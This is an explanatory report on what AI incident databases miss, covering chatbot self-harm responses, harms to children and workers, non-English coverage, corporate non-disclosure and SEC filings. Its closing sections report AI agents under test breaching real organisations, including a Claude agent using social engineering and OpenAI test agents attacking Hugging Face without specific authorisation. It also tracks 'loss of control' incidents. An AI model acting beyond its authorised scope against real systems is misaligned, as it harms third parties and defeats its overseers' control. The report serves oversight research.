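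The annual totals don't show when the weekly number of undesired responses rose and fell. Under Mengesha and colleagues' assumptions, it rose almost fivefold between January 2024 and July 2025, then fell below its starting point by December. About four-fifths of the 2025 total comes from the first seven months. The researchers acknowledge that their method has a weakness, because it treats a rise and fall within a period as a steady change. It is fair to say that 2025 as a whole was worse than 2024, but not that the problem was still growing at the end of the year.

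### How far the estimate can be trusted

Dividing the three individual cases in AIM by the estimated 4 million undesired responses in 2025 does not give the probability that a death or injury is reported. The AIM cases involve suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm, while the estimate counts poor responses, whatever happened afterwards. Some users will have ignored the response, some will have received help elsewhere, and some may have come to harm without anyone connecting it with a chatbot. Nobody knows how many users belong in each group.

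An undesired response is also not always harmful. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes responses that "fall short of our desired behavior". A response could fall short because it was clumsy or incomplete, without encouraging self-harm. The researchers count all such responses as failures to discourage self-harm, so their total is probably too high.

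The larger difficulty is that the 60% is based on figures OpenAI obtained from what it called "challenging self harm and suicide conversations", which are not a random sample of what users write. Developers choose hard cases because they are more likely to expose a model's weaknesses, so applying the failure rate from these cases to millions of ordinary conversations may greatly overstate the total. Mengesha and colleagues allow for a twofold error in either direction, which puts the 2025 figure between 2 and 8 million. If ordinary conversations went wrong only a tenth as often as the tests, the true figure would be about 400,000, well below this range.

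How much the models improved is uncertain too. *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm*, from the Las Vegas television station KTNV, reports that OpenAI's internal figures showed a 65% reduction in undesired responses to conversations about suicide and self-harm. Independent clinicians who reviewed challenging test cases found a 52% reduction compared with GPT-4o, ChatGPT's earlier model. The estimate uses a drop from 60% to 8%, a reduction of almost 87%. If the failure rate had instead fallen by 52% from August 2025, it would have been about 29% for the rest of the year, and the 2025 total would have been a little over 5 million. The estimated rise since 2024 would be more than twofold instead of 1.7-fold.

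The 0.15% figure also has weaknesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that it represents about 1.2 million people a week worldwide, but also reports OpenAI's warning that its figures are rough estimates. OpenAI measured the share in 2025, and nobody knows whether it was the same in early 2024. It covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so it may leave out people who mention self-harm in vaguer terms. Some users will have had several such conversations in a week, which would make the estimate too low. The method also counts a conversation more than once if it continues for more than a week, as some will have.

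The estimate that 243 million Americans used chatbots each week in December 2025 also looks too high. Elsewhere in their paper, Mengesha and colleagues put the number of American adults who use the internet at about 249 million. Some chatbot users are teenagers, but it is hard to believe that almost every adult online used a chatbot weekly. More likely, the method counts people once for each chatbot they use, or the American share of users was below 18%. Either error would make the 2025 figures too high.

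Other companies might have better or worse records than OpenAI. Mengesha and colleagues note that Google had not published comparable data for Gemini by May 2026. Character.AI, where users talk to invented personas, had 45 million monthly users in 2025, far fewer than ChatGPT. But such services are popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the high-profile suicide cases, and the personas tend to agree with users rather than challenge them. An average based on ChatGPT could miss a high rate of harm among users of these services.

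For these reasons, the 4 million figure is best read as a rough indication of scale. The main conclusion would hold even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, because there would still have been about 40,000 undesired responses in 2025, almost none of which became entries of their own. Mengesha and colleagues say that such a conversation is unlikely to enter a database unless it leads to physical harm. The exceptions are mostly safety tests and articles about the general pattern, which don't describe what happened to a particular user.

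The estimate is also possible only because OpenAI chose to publish some of its data. The company itself decided which conversations to measure and what counted as a desired response. Without its disclosure, the public evidence would have been a few deaths and lawsuits, with no way to tell whether they were isolated cases or part of a much larger problem.

### Harms to children

Children have even less chance than adults of putting a private harm on record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* examines 1,331 incidents, and in every one the account comes from someone other than a child, such as a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform. An adult therefore has to notice the harm first and think it serious enough to report. A parent who discovers a fake nude image of their daughter will know at once that something is wrong, but could easily mistake her growing dependence on a chatbot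 for ordinary time spent on a phone.

The mix of recorded harms fits this explanation. Sexualisation accounts for 316 incidents and sexual exploitation for 131, together about a third of the collection. Addiction or compulsive use accounts for 79 and emotional distress for 36. The researchers warn against concluding that sexualisation is a bigger problem than dependence, because dependence builds up in private and seldom produces a reportable event.

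Two of their cases show the difference. In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images. The images spread through messaging groups, so there were identifiable victims, many witnesses and evidence on people's phones. In the other case, a fourteen-year-old developed a relationship with a Character.AI persona over several months and died by suicide. The researchers coded the harm as loss of life and the months of emotional dependence as the way the system failed, not as a harm in itself. If the relationship had continued without a death or a lawsuit, it would probably never have been recorded.

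The collection does include some slow harms. Psychological harm is its second-largest category for individual children, with 409 incidents. The collection also covers TikTok's promotion of suicide-related content to vulnerable teenagers, which Amnesty International investigated. Such investigations can make a gradual harm visible by giving the press a finding to report. However, 1,143 of the 1,331 incidents come from AIM, which often accepts articles about general patterns. The 79 incidents of addiction or compulsive use may therefore include articles about a general concern as well as cases of individual children.

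The classification is reasonably good but not precise. Two coders sorted the incidents, and on a sample of 150 their agreement on categories of harm reached 0.73 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale that corrects for chance and on which 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions. Small differences between categories could therefore come from coding decisions, but the gap between 447 incidents of sexual harm and 79 of compulsive use is probably too large for that. It is still unclear how much of the gap reflects how often these harms occur and how much reflects what adults notice and report.

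### Harms to workers

Harm to workers can be private, diffuse or both. An applicant rejected by a hiring algorithm may never learn that software made the decision. If a company gradually hires fewer people because AI does part of the work, nobody in particular has lost a job. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) examined how well AIM and the AIID capture such harms and got very different numbers from the two databases.

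AIM returned 600 incidents that affected workers in the United States between January 2023 and the start of August 2024. In the AIID, Ledford identified only 57 labour-related incidents among the 721 in the entire database at that time. At first sight, AIM seems to record ten times as much harm to workers, or the AIID to miss nine cases out of ten. The comparison supports neither conclusion, because Ledford had to use a different method for each database:

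| | AIM | AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Period and place | United States, January 2023 to 1 August 2024 | All entries up to 1 August 2024 |
| How incidents qualified | AIM's software had tagged "workers" as affected | Ledford searched for keywords, then classified the results by hand |
| Harm that had not yet happened | Included, at 35% of the total | Excluded |
| Result | 600 | 57 |

Without the future threats, AIM's total falls to about 390, and some of these will be duplicates. AIM's tag is also broader than Ledford's test. It covers people who build AI systems, such as engineers under pressure at an AI company, as well as people whose work AI replaces or changes. In the AIID, Ledford left out disputes over how AI companies are managed internally, errors in unemployment benefits and most deepfakes.

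The AIID figure could also be too low because the search would have missed incidents whose news reports didn't use one of Ledford's seven terms, such as "hiring", "scheduling" and "worker death". The search found 126 incidents to check by hand. All six that matched "scheduling" concerned labour, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" did, because that word often referred to payments to consumers.

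Harm to workers can be hard to find even after it has entered a database. AIM had one relevant label, "workers", and the AIID had no direct way to filter for them. Classification often depended on how a journalist told the story. Some journalists covering Amazon's recruiting tool, which marked down female applicants, blamed biased data, while others praised such algorithms as better than human judgment. A search for labour harms may miss a serious harm to workers if the articles about the incident mention it only in the background.

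News coverage also influences which workers appear in the databases. In AIM, incidents affecting workers were concentrated in arts, entertainment and recreation, and 70% of the incidents in that sector were future threats. Ledford points to the Hollywood strikes, in which performers and writers demanded limits on the use of AI. The strikes had well-known participants, a union and a clear start date, so they attracted heavy coverage regardless of whether entertainment workers were more exposed than people in other industries. A call centre that gradually stops replacing staff who leave has none of these features, and the people it would otherwise have hired cannot know they were affected.

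## What is missed outside the English-language press?

Suppose a lender's scoring model wrongly turns down farmers in rural Ethiopia. If no journalist there covers such cases, there will be no article for any database to find, in any language. If a local paper runs the story in Amharic, a database that depends on English will miss it. If a foreign news agency then picks the story up, the database may record the harm, but from a short English summary with less detail than the local reporters had.

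All three gaps leave a country with few entries, or entries with little detail, so they are easy to confuse. Better translation would add the Amharic article to the database, but it wouldn't help in places where nobody wrote an article.

### What the AI Incident Database reads

Until August 2022, every report in the AIID was in English. McGregor and Varela (2022), in *Multilingual Incident Reporting*, announced that the database would accept reports in 133 languages and translate them by machine. They argued that incidents need to be shared across languages because a system built in one country and used in another will fail in ways its designers didn't foresee. One of their examples was a Chinese camera system that shamed a woman for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus. That incident was already in the database, so it must have come from English-language coverage.

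The site was at first available only in English and Spanish because the founders did not trust the weakest translations. They found even translations between those two languages "interpretable, but awkward and inconsistent", but considered them good enough for finding and sharing incidents.

More than two years later, Richards and colleagues found that submissions still came almost exclusively from English-language media. The web form could accept an article in Amharic, but somebody had to find and submit it. Some contributors use translation tools to do this, but the new form did not change what the others read. An incident in a country where few people publish in English therefore usually has to become international news before anyone submits it.

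### What the OECD's monitor reads

It is harder to establish which languages the OECD's monitor, AIM, covers. The OECD's *Event Registry data* page, which describes the method used before November 2024, says the news feed processed more than 150,000 English articles a day. The detection software of that period was built on RoBERTa, a language model trained on English text. It checked each sentence separately for a description of an AI incident involving two named things, such as Tesla and Autopilot. In validation it caught 90% of only 245 incidents, all in sentences that someone had already selected. That result does not show how many incidents the monitor missed in the Turkish or Polish press.

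The current methodology repeats the figure of 150,000 articles a day but drops the word "English" and names no languages. Elsewhere the OECD describes the feed as 150,000 news sources and over a million stories a day. These descriptions can't all refer to the same thing. The methodology also gives no breakdown of entries by language or country.

On 28 April 2026, the 17 newest entries on the OECD's *AIM* page included four from China, three from Türkiye and two each from South Korea, the United States and the United Kingdom. Taiwan, India and Romania had one each, and one entry had no country label. These entries cover only two days of news, so they cannot establish any country's share of the whole database, but AIM clearly picks up many events from outside the English-speaking world. However, the label shows where an event happened, and AIM may have found an event in China through an article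 in English.

A country can also have many entries without much recorded harm. All three Turkish entries were hazards: bar associations objecting to a proposed legal service, a demonstration of armed drones, and an intelligence academy's report on cyber threats. One of the Korean entries was labelled an incident even though it described a securities firm's software preventing harm by blocking suspicious transactions.

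Small countries are even harder to judge. In August 2024 the monitor had 12,883 entries, and Grobelnik and colleagues, who helped build it, found only two for Slovenia. Slovenia has about one in 4,000 of the world's people, so its proportional share would have been about three. One of the two, the entry on Microsoft's emissions, had nothing to do with Slovenia, which leaves at most one. With numbers this small, nobody can tell whether AIM was missing Slovenian incidents or there were few to find.

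### What ranking outlets by country can repair

AIM uses national rankings to choose the three articles behind each summary, so a leading Spanish newspaper can compete with CNN. This makes the summary of a Spanish event more likely to draw on first-hand reporting. If AIM used a single worldwide ranking, large American and British outlets would probably supply most of the articles.

But the ranking only chooses among articles AIM has already found about an event it has already accepted, so it cannot add an event that the local press ignored. As the OECD describes it, the ranking also gives no preference to outlets from the country where the harm occurred, so top newspapers in India and the United States could supply most of the summary of an event in Spain. A small regional paper that broke the story may rank too low to be used.

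### A Spanish case in both databases

The fake nude images that circulated among students in Almendralejo, a Spanish town of about 34,000 people, show how much the choice of sources matters. Both databases recorded the case, but from different sources and at different stages. Futurism, an American technology site, credited the Spanish newspaper *El País* for its account of a 14-year-old girl who learned on her first day back at school that a boy had seen a fake nude image of her.

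| | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Date on the entry | 17 September 2023 | 6 November 2025 |
| Main subject | The images and the police investigation | A fine from the Spanish Data Protection Agency |
| Sources | 11 reports, all in English | 27 of the first 33 articles are in Spanish |
| Examples | CNN, BBC, Euronews | *El Mundo*, *El País*, *El Periódico Extremadura* |

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 610* page does not show when the case was added, but the numbering helps date it. Incident 597 is a similar case at a New Jersey high school, which learned of it only in October 2023. If editors assigned the numbers in order, they created the entry on the Spanish case at least a couple of weeks after the images became news, and possibly much later.

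AIM's entry, the OECD's *Spain Fines Minors for AI-Generated Sexual Images of Adolescents* (2025), covers what happened two years later. AIM may have a separate entry for the original events. Its entry for a similar case near Madrid, the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Nude Images of Minors Circulated in Alcalá de Henares* (2023), is dated 22 September 2023. But the OECD has been reprocessing its older entries, so that date is weak evidence that AIM was recording such cases at the time.

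The AIID's entry leaves out how the case ended. Ten of its eleven reports date from 2023, and the other is a 2025 *Times of Malta* article about deepfake apps and children. None of the headlines mentions the fine, which several Spanish newspapers called the first of its kind in Europe. The entry's fields also don't identify the app. AIM's note on an article from Xataka, a Spanish technology site, names it as ClothOff. The same app appears in a later case in southern Spain, so anyone who searched the AIID's system field for ClothOff would miss this connection between the two cases.

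The New Jersey case is much better documented. Richards and her co-authors could use 21 reports that editors had tagged as responses to trace what the parents, school, police and legislators did, even though the police had not recovered any images. The Almendralejo case had at least as much to follow, including a juvenile court that imposed educational measures, but most of the reporting was in Spanish. A researcher who used the AIID to study how communities respond to deepfakes would learn more about New Jersey than about Extremadura. This is only one pair of cases, and part of the difference may come from how long each submitter kept searching.

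Smaller Spanish cases do reach both databases. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 933* covers a teenager in Palma de Mallorca who allegedly made fake nude images of five classmates. Another of its entries covers images made in Valencia in December 2024, which news outlets did not begin reporting widely until the following July. In AIM, the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Nude Images of 22 Women Lead to Criminal Investigation* (2026) covers a case in the town of Silleda. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Nudes of 18 Minors Spark Investigation in Almería* (2026) covers the later ClothOff case, which a provincial cybercrime prosecutor made public.

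Spain is a fairly easy test, however, because it has a large press, a data protection agency that issues fines and prosecutors who specialise in cybercrime, and hundreds of millions of people speak its main language. In countries without those institutions, the same images might circulate without anyone writing an article for AIM to find.

Regional organisations can help a story reach an international database. One of the AIID's eleven reports on Almendralejo comes from AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based non-profit that studies automated decision-making and publishes in English. Richards and her co-authors list AlgorithmWatch's *Tracing the Tracers* project among other efforts to document AI incidents. The project followed automated systems that authorities introduced during the Covid-19 pandemic, so it is narrower than the AIID in both subject and region. A regional tracker adds most when its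 staff read the local press, because one that only filters AIM's entries by country will have the same gaps as AIM.

### The same technology, different news

A database that covered news in every language would still reflect what each country's press considers newsworthy. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, compared coverage of AI risks in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa between January 2022 and October 2024. They searched a global news index for 40 AI-related keywords and found 921,057 links, of which 178,172 led to sites on a list of recognised news sites. They could download 31,252 articles from 115 sites. Most of the others had disappeared or were behind paywalls.

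The language model GPT-4o classified 20,935 of the articles as describing some effect of AI, good or bad. The researchers then used a model to sort the negative effects into the seven categories of an MIT risk classification. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common overall, but they made up a substantially smaller share of coverage in India and Israel than in the other four countries. Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI, while left-leaning ones wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental risks.

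If a database took equal numbers of articles from Britain and India, it would probably end up with fewer Indian entries about jobs or the environment, even if those harms were equally common in both countries. Politics could affect the AIID in a similar way, since contributors who read mostly left-leaning outlets would come across a different mix of harms. Both points are inferences, however. Allaham and colleagues studied articles about risks in general, many of which would not qualify as incidents, and some of the national differences may reflect real differences in how people use AI.

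The study's search for articles also has a problem similar to the databases' own, because 31 of its 40 keywords came from the *New York Times* and the other nine from articles in the AIID. Articles by Indian or South African journalists who described the same technology in other words were less likely to be included. The sample also leaves out everything published in Hindi, Hebrew or Zulu.

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, looked at how the press presents AI rather than which risks it covers. They collected 8,924 articles about AI, and 4,000 about other subjects for comparison, from 12 major English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The articles were published between January 2022 and September 2024. The researchers used two language models to state the lesson each article implied, then checked whether that lesson was cautionary,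 for example about risk, harm or regulation.

North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson than those from the other regions. The gap fell to 5.0 points once the researchers allowed for how negative each article was. They conclude that much of the difference comes from the generally negative tone of North American news. That adjustment may go too far, because an article that warns about AI will often be rated negative for that very reason. The comparison articles are better evidence for their conclusion:

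| Estimated chance that an article is negative | North America | Other regions |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI | 33.1% | 12.8–14.7% |
| Articles about other subjects | 40.8% | 14.9–24.5% |

North American journalists were more negative than others about everything, and somewhat less negative about AI than about the rest of the news.

This difference carries over into incident databases, whatever its cause. If a delivery robot knocked someone over, a Canadian newspaper might lead with the injury, while a newspaper elsewhere might mention it near the end of an article about its country's progress in robotics. AIM's language models and the AIID's contributors would both be more likely to identify an incident from the first article. More entries from North America are therefore poor evidence that AI does more harm there.

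Piper and Pearman did not test this on a database, and their sample included only English-language newspapers. In China or the Middle East, such newspapers are written partly for foreigners and may present AI more favourably than newspapers in Chinese or Arabic do. If so, the local-language press may contain many accounts of harm that their study and an English-language database would both miss.

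## Which failures inside companies stay out of the record?

Newspapers can only report a failure that someone outside the company hears about. When an insurer's software puts claims in the wrong order, the insurer's staff and the software supplier may be the only ones who know.

### How a business failure stays private

Suppose an insurer uses a language model to sort claims by urgency, and for six weeks the model sends several hundred urgent claims to the back of the queue. The customers wait longer for their money, but few would suspect AI, because insurers are often slow. Eventually a manager notices the pattern and calls the supplier, which corrects the model.

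A failure like this can stay private without anyone behaving dishonestly. The contract between the insurer and its supplier probably has a confidentiality clause. If they argue about who should pay for the damage, they will probably settle, and the settlement will have a confidentiality clause too. If they settle before anyone sues, there will be no public court record. The insurer also doesn't want to alarm its customers, and the supplier doesn't want to lose other buyers. The engineer who fixes the fault may log it as a data error because the company's fault-tracking system has no category for AI. The insurer would then struggle to find the failure a year later, even if it wanted to publish its AI failures.

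There is little direct evidence of how often each of these things happens, since the companies themselves would have to supply it. But Mengesha and colleagues list incentives against disclosure and the lack of an institutional record among the features that make a harm unlikely to become a database entry. Their interviews also suggest that companies know little about one another's failures. People in financial services described compliance teams that relied on news links shared informally among colleagues.

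In business deployments, the evidence of a failure tends to be split between the company that supplies the AI and the company that buys it. The buyer sees the bad results but may know little about the model behind them. Richards and colleagues note in *Whose Risks Count?* that suppliers can also change a system without telling the companies that use it, so the buyer might never learn that an update caused its problem. By contrast, they found that the same organisation had both developed and deployed the system in almost 45% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID). Many of these incidents involved social media feeds or Tesla cars, whose users can complain in public.

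Even if the manager told a journalist, the AIID's editors might not accept the case. They ask whether the harm went beyond ordinary inconvenience, and a late payment might not. If a claimant lost her home while she waited, the harm would be serious enough, but somebody would first have to connect her loss with the software.

### What companies disclose about public incidents

Companies volunteer little even when the press already has the story. The figure of 5.8% for newer AIID incidents with an official response overstates how often they respond. Richards and colleagues examined the 163 reports that editors had tagged as responses, which belonged to 48 incidents, and found that 97% of the reports did not meet the database's own definition. It defines a response as an official public statement from an organisation allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system. Some of the reports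 recorded the reactions of parents, victims or lawmakers. Others contained a comment the company gave to a journalist or regulator who asked for one.

Only five reports were official statements that the organisation had volunteered, so they cover at most five of the 962 incidents, or about 0.5%. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages. The operator of a security robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy issued its first "Field Incident Report", and Google issued a statement on inaccurate historical images from Gemini. The organisations promised to improve, but they did not explain what they had learned or what they would do differently. Companies may have published other accounts that nobody submitted to the AIID, so the 0.5% reflects only the disclosures in the database.

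Companies that commented on request often blamed someone else. After hospital researchers exposed errors in the sepsis-prediction algorithm, a spokesperson for its developer said that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. After *Sports Illustrated* was accused of running AI-generated articles under fake authors' names, its publisher's spokesperson said that an outside supplier had assured the company that people wrote the articles. Outsiders cannot tell from either comment which company's mistake caused the failure.

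Richards and her co-authors also found tentative evidence that organisations get more substantial responses than individuals when an AI system harms them. Microsoft opened an investigation within a month of one incident that harmed an organisation, but responded to users of its Tay chatbot with a blog post. The comparison is based on very few cases. If the pattern holds more widely, business customers have less reason than members of the public to go to the press, because they can get the supplier's attention in private.

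*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analysed 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024 in the AIAAIC Repository and recorded who first made each one public. Here too, developers, organisations that had adopted AI and government bodies disclosed few incidents. The researchers therefore warn that failures in these organisations' internal processes are missing from their analysis or underrepresented.

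The researchers assigned each incident to one or more stages in the life of an AI system. They linked 124 incidents to the stage at which people use a system for a particular task, but only 29 to training. Twenty-eight of those 29 concerned companies that had reused people's data to train AI, a practice that users can sometimes discover from the terms of service. Only one concerned biased or false material in the training data. Outsiders can see a deepfake but can seldom inspect a training set, so one case in two years is poor evidence that bad training data is rare.

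Some internal failures in the collection became public because someone exposed them without the company's consent. Hackers broke into an AI hiring chatbot and reached information about job applicants. A whistleblower accused an autonomous-vehicle company of marketing its technology despite known safety problems. An ordinary fault in a claims department is unlikely to be exposed in either way.

The 202 incidents are also a selection from AIAAIC's entries. The researchers started with reports that AIAAIC had labelled as privacy or ethics issues, then checked 20 other reports at random and found that 12 also fitted their definitions. They kept to the labelled set because the additional cases showed no new patterns. This is reasonable in a study of the kinds of incident that occur, but it means that 202 is not a full count of such incidents, even of the public ones.

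### Do company filings fill the gap?

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they may be liable if their statements are misleading. In principle, their filings could reveal failures that no journalist has found.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) covers more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but many of the passages were generic. Readers can't tell from a warning that AI systems might make mistakes whether a company has had no failures or hundreds.

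*Whose Risks Count?* compared such warnings with actual incidents. It drew on 9,001 incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. Of these, 2,230 involved a company registered with the SEC, and 1,901 had suitable filings both before and after the incident. The researchers sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk and looked for matches.

Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had disclosed that type of risk in a filing before the incident and disclosed it again in a filing afterwards. In the same month as the incident, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet mentioned no risk of that type in either filing.

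| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

A match means only that a company had mentioned the same type of risk, so the matches do not show that companies disclosed half of their incidents. Almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. After another 23, the company revised an existing warning to mention the product, technology or harm involved. Together, these make up about 3% of the incidents.

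Meta's annual report of January 2026 is a typical case. The company added a warning that problems with AI agents might occur, including "prompt injection" (hidden instructions that hijack a model). According to the researchers, such problems had already occurred at Meta.

In a separate study cited by *Whose Risks Count?*, Chincholikar and Chawla traced AI incidents into later SEC filings and found a specific disclosure for 1.3% of them. They looked at what companies wrote after an incident, whereas *Whose Risks Count?* also checks whether companies had warned of that kind of harm beforehand. Its figure of 1.7% is close to theirs, which suggests that the low rate doesn't depend on one team's method.

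However, both teams started with incidents that were already public, so neither could count the failures that stayed hidden. A company that seldom mentions failures the press has covered seems unlikely to volunteer many that the press has missed, but this is an inference. To test it, researchers would have to search the filings for harms missing from the databases. The data from *Whose Risks Count?* would allow a first attempt, because it separates harms a company describes as possible from harms it admits to having experienced.

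The filings are weakest for failures like the insurer's, where a company uses a system that somebody else built. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand in 58% of the incidents where they supplied the system, but in only 24% of those where they just deployed it. The researchers suggest that companies that deploy others' systems may rely on general warnings about defective products.

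A company's size can also affect what it discloses. Amazon had a relevant warning in force for 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple for 12 of its 72. An AI failure that would ruin a small supplier may not matter to an investor in Amazon, so Amazon may have no duty to mention it. Many AI developers don't file with the SEC. The researchers linked OpenAI, which is privately held, to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

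In 2022, 68% of incidents involved a type of risk that the company had never disclosed. By the first half of 2026, that share had fallen to 26%. Companies may have become more candid, or they may just be listing more risks. The latter happened with cybersecurity. Companies' warnings were once associated with later breaches, but after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began to disclose cybersecurity risks regardless of how exposed they were, and the association weakened.

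More specific rules could make filings more useful. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) want the SEC to define which AI incidents are important enough to disclose. Their examples include major service outages and errors that require a company to compensate or otherwise help large numbers of customers. The AIID normally excludes outages, so such filings would cover some business failures outside its scope, as well as some its contributors never hear about. The insurer's misplaced claims might qualify if they were serious enough to matter to investors.

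### Breaches at financial firms

Banks and insurers often have to disclose data breaches, so a breach there is less likely to stay secret. AI's role in the attack can still go unrecorded, because the organisation that reports the breach may not know how the attacker prepared it. Mengesha and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to count AI-enabled cyberattacks that caused data breaches at financial firms with 1,000 or more employees.

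They searched the AIID and AIM for matching incidents, then looked at the breach totals in the annual reports of Verizon, a US telecoms company that collects data from its own investigators, insurers, police forces and others:

| | November 2023 to October 2024 | November 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching incidents in the AIID | 1 | 2 |
| Matching incidents in AIM | 3 | 4 |
| Breaches at financial firms known to have 1,000 or more employees | 117 | 50 |
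| Breaches at financial firms of any size | 927 | 1,300 |

The breach totals don't separate out attacks that used AI. If all 927 breaches in the earlier year involved AI, AIM's three matches would be about 0.3% of them. If only 1% did, the three matches would be about a third of the AI-related breaches. The reporting probability is therefore uncertain by a factor of a hundred, even before accounting for breaches that never reached Verizon. These figures are also rough because the AIM search covered only large firms.

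Counting only the large firms does not solve the problem. The number of breaches known to involve them fell from 117 to 50, which would make AIM's share appear to rise from under 3% to 8%. Mengesha and colleagues think the number probably fell because of changes in who contributed data to Verizon, not because attacks declined. Verizon also didn't know the firm's size in 648 breaches in the earlier year and 892 in the later one, and some of those firms may have been large.

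The evidence needed to identify an AI-enabled breach is often split between the company that was attacked and the company that runs the AI. A bank's investigators can work out which records the attacker copied but may be unable to tell whether a chatbot helped write the malicious email. The chatbot's operator may see the attacker's requests without knowing whether the attack succeeded. For example, Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 malicious users it had identified between March 2025 and February 2026. The typical user had asked Claude for help with about 15 attack techniques. This is good evidence that attackers use AI widely, but it doesn't show which of the 1,300 financial breaches these users caused.

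Even with complete records, people would disagree about which attacks count as AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues count any use of AI in support of an attack, so they assume that nearly all sophisticated attacks on the sector now qualify. The AIID's editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened without AI. Verizon judges that attackers mainly use AI to speed up and scale up familiar techniques, so many AI-assisted breaches could fail the editors' test.

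General warnings about the threat reach the databases more easily. For instance, AIM includes an article about criminals' growing use of AI against financial institutions. The OECD's classifier labelled it a hazard because the article described no specific attack that had caused harm. A reader of AIM could therefore find many warnings about AI-enabled attacks on banks but few incidents, while Verizon counts the breaches in its statistics without mentioning AI.

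Verizon's data also seem to miss the less serious cases. At large financial firms, about 87% of the recorded security incidents in the earlier year were confirmed breaches, and about 96% in the later one. Attackers are unlikely to succeed nearly every time. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that firms deal with lesser incidents internally and call in outside investigators only when they suspect data has been stolen. They concluded that the public evidence could not show whether the problem was growing.

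### AI agents and disclosure delays

AI agents may fail during a developer's own tests, and the developer then holds most of the evidence. Two cases in the summer of 2026 became public in very different ways.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press coverage of it. Anadolu Agency reported another case in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

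| | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Anthropic's models and three organisations |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July 2026 | During tests dating back to April 2026 |
| First disclosure | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 30 July, by Anthropic |
| Delay | 3 to 5 days | 3 to 4 months for the earliest tests |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI established that its own agents had probably carried it out. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, the timing of any disclosure would have depended on OpenAI. OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, published fuller accounts on 26 August.

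A company needs time to establish what happened, warn the organisations affected and close the gap that its system exploited, so a delay in disclosure is not in itself evidence of concealment. But the delay leaves the record temporarily incomplete. Anyone who searched the databases in June for agent incidents would have missed the breaches that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July, although the tests went back to April.

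Delays in reporting can also lead databases to list the same event under different months. Under the AIID's dating rule, a case from April is listed under April even if editors add it in August, whereas AIM would normally list it under late July or August, when the news appeared. A chart of agent incidents could therefore show a rise in spring or in summer, depending on the database.

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, published on 6 August 2026 by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, discusses three cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. In one, a Claude agent used social engineering (deceiving people to get access or information) during a cybersecurity test that the UK's AI Security Institute had permitted. Nobody had specifically authorised the agents' actions against real systems. IST lists disclosure standards among the questions that policymakers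 and developers have yet to settle. Without such standards, an outsider cannot tell whether a developer that reports no incidents has had none or has chosen a higher threshold for reporting them.

It is also unclear how many incidents such a case should count as. Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026) reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The AIID would usually count a three-day attack on one company as a single incident, but a tracker that counted each agent's behaviour separately could record several hundred.

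### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Loss of Control Observatory looks for agent failures in accounts that people post on the social network X, without waiting for a newspaper or developer to report them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation, runs the Observatory with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. Eastern Eye (2026), a British newspaper, reports that the Observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 by the time of its article.

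The Observatory recorded more than 300 of the incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The AIID covers AI systems of every kind, but Atherton counted only 109 new incidents in it between February and April and 148 between May and July. The three-month total of 148 is about half of what the Observatory recorded in July.

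A programmer can describe on X what an agent did to a project without persuading a journalist to write about it, which avoids one of the main obstacles to recording business failures. But somebody still has to notice the behaviour, recognise that it matters and decide to make it public. Eastern Eye reports that most of the people who posted this year's cases were software developers using AI at work. They are unusually good witnesses because they often know exactly what they asked an agent to do and can check the code it changed.

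An office worker whose agent sends a client the wrong document may not realise that the agent ignored an instruction. Even if she does, her employer may forbid her to discuss it online. Reports from people who use other social networks will also be missing. The Observatory believes its figures underestimate the problem.

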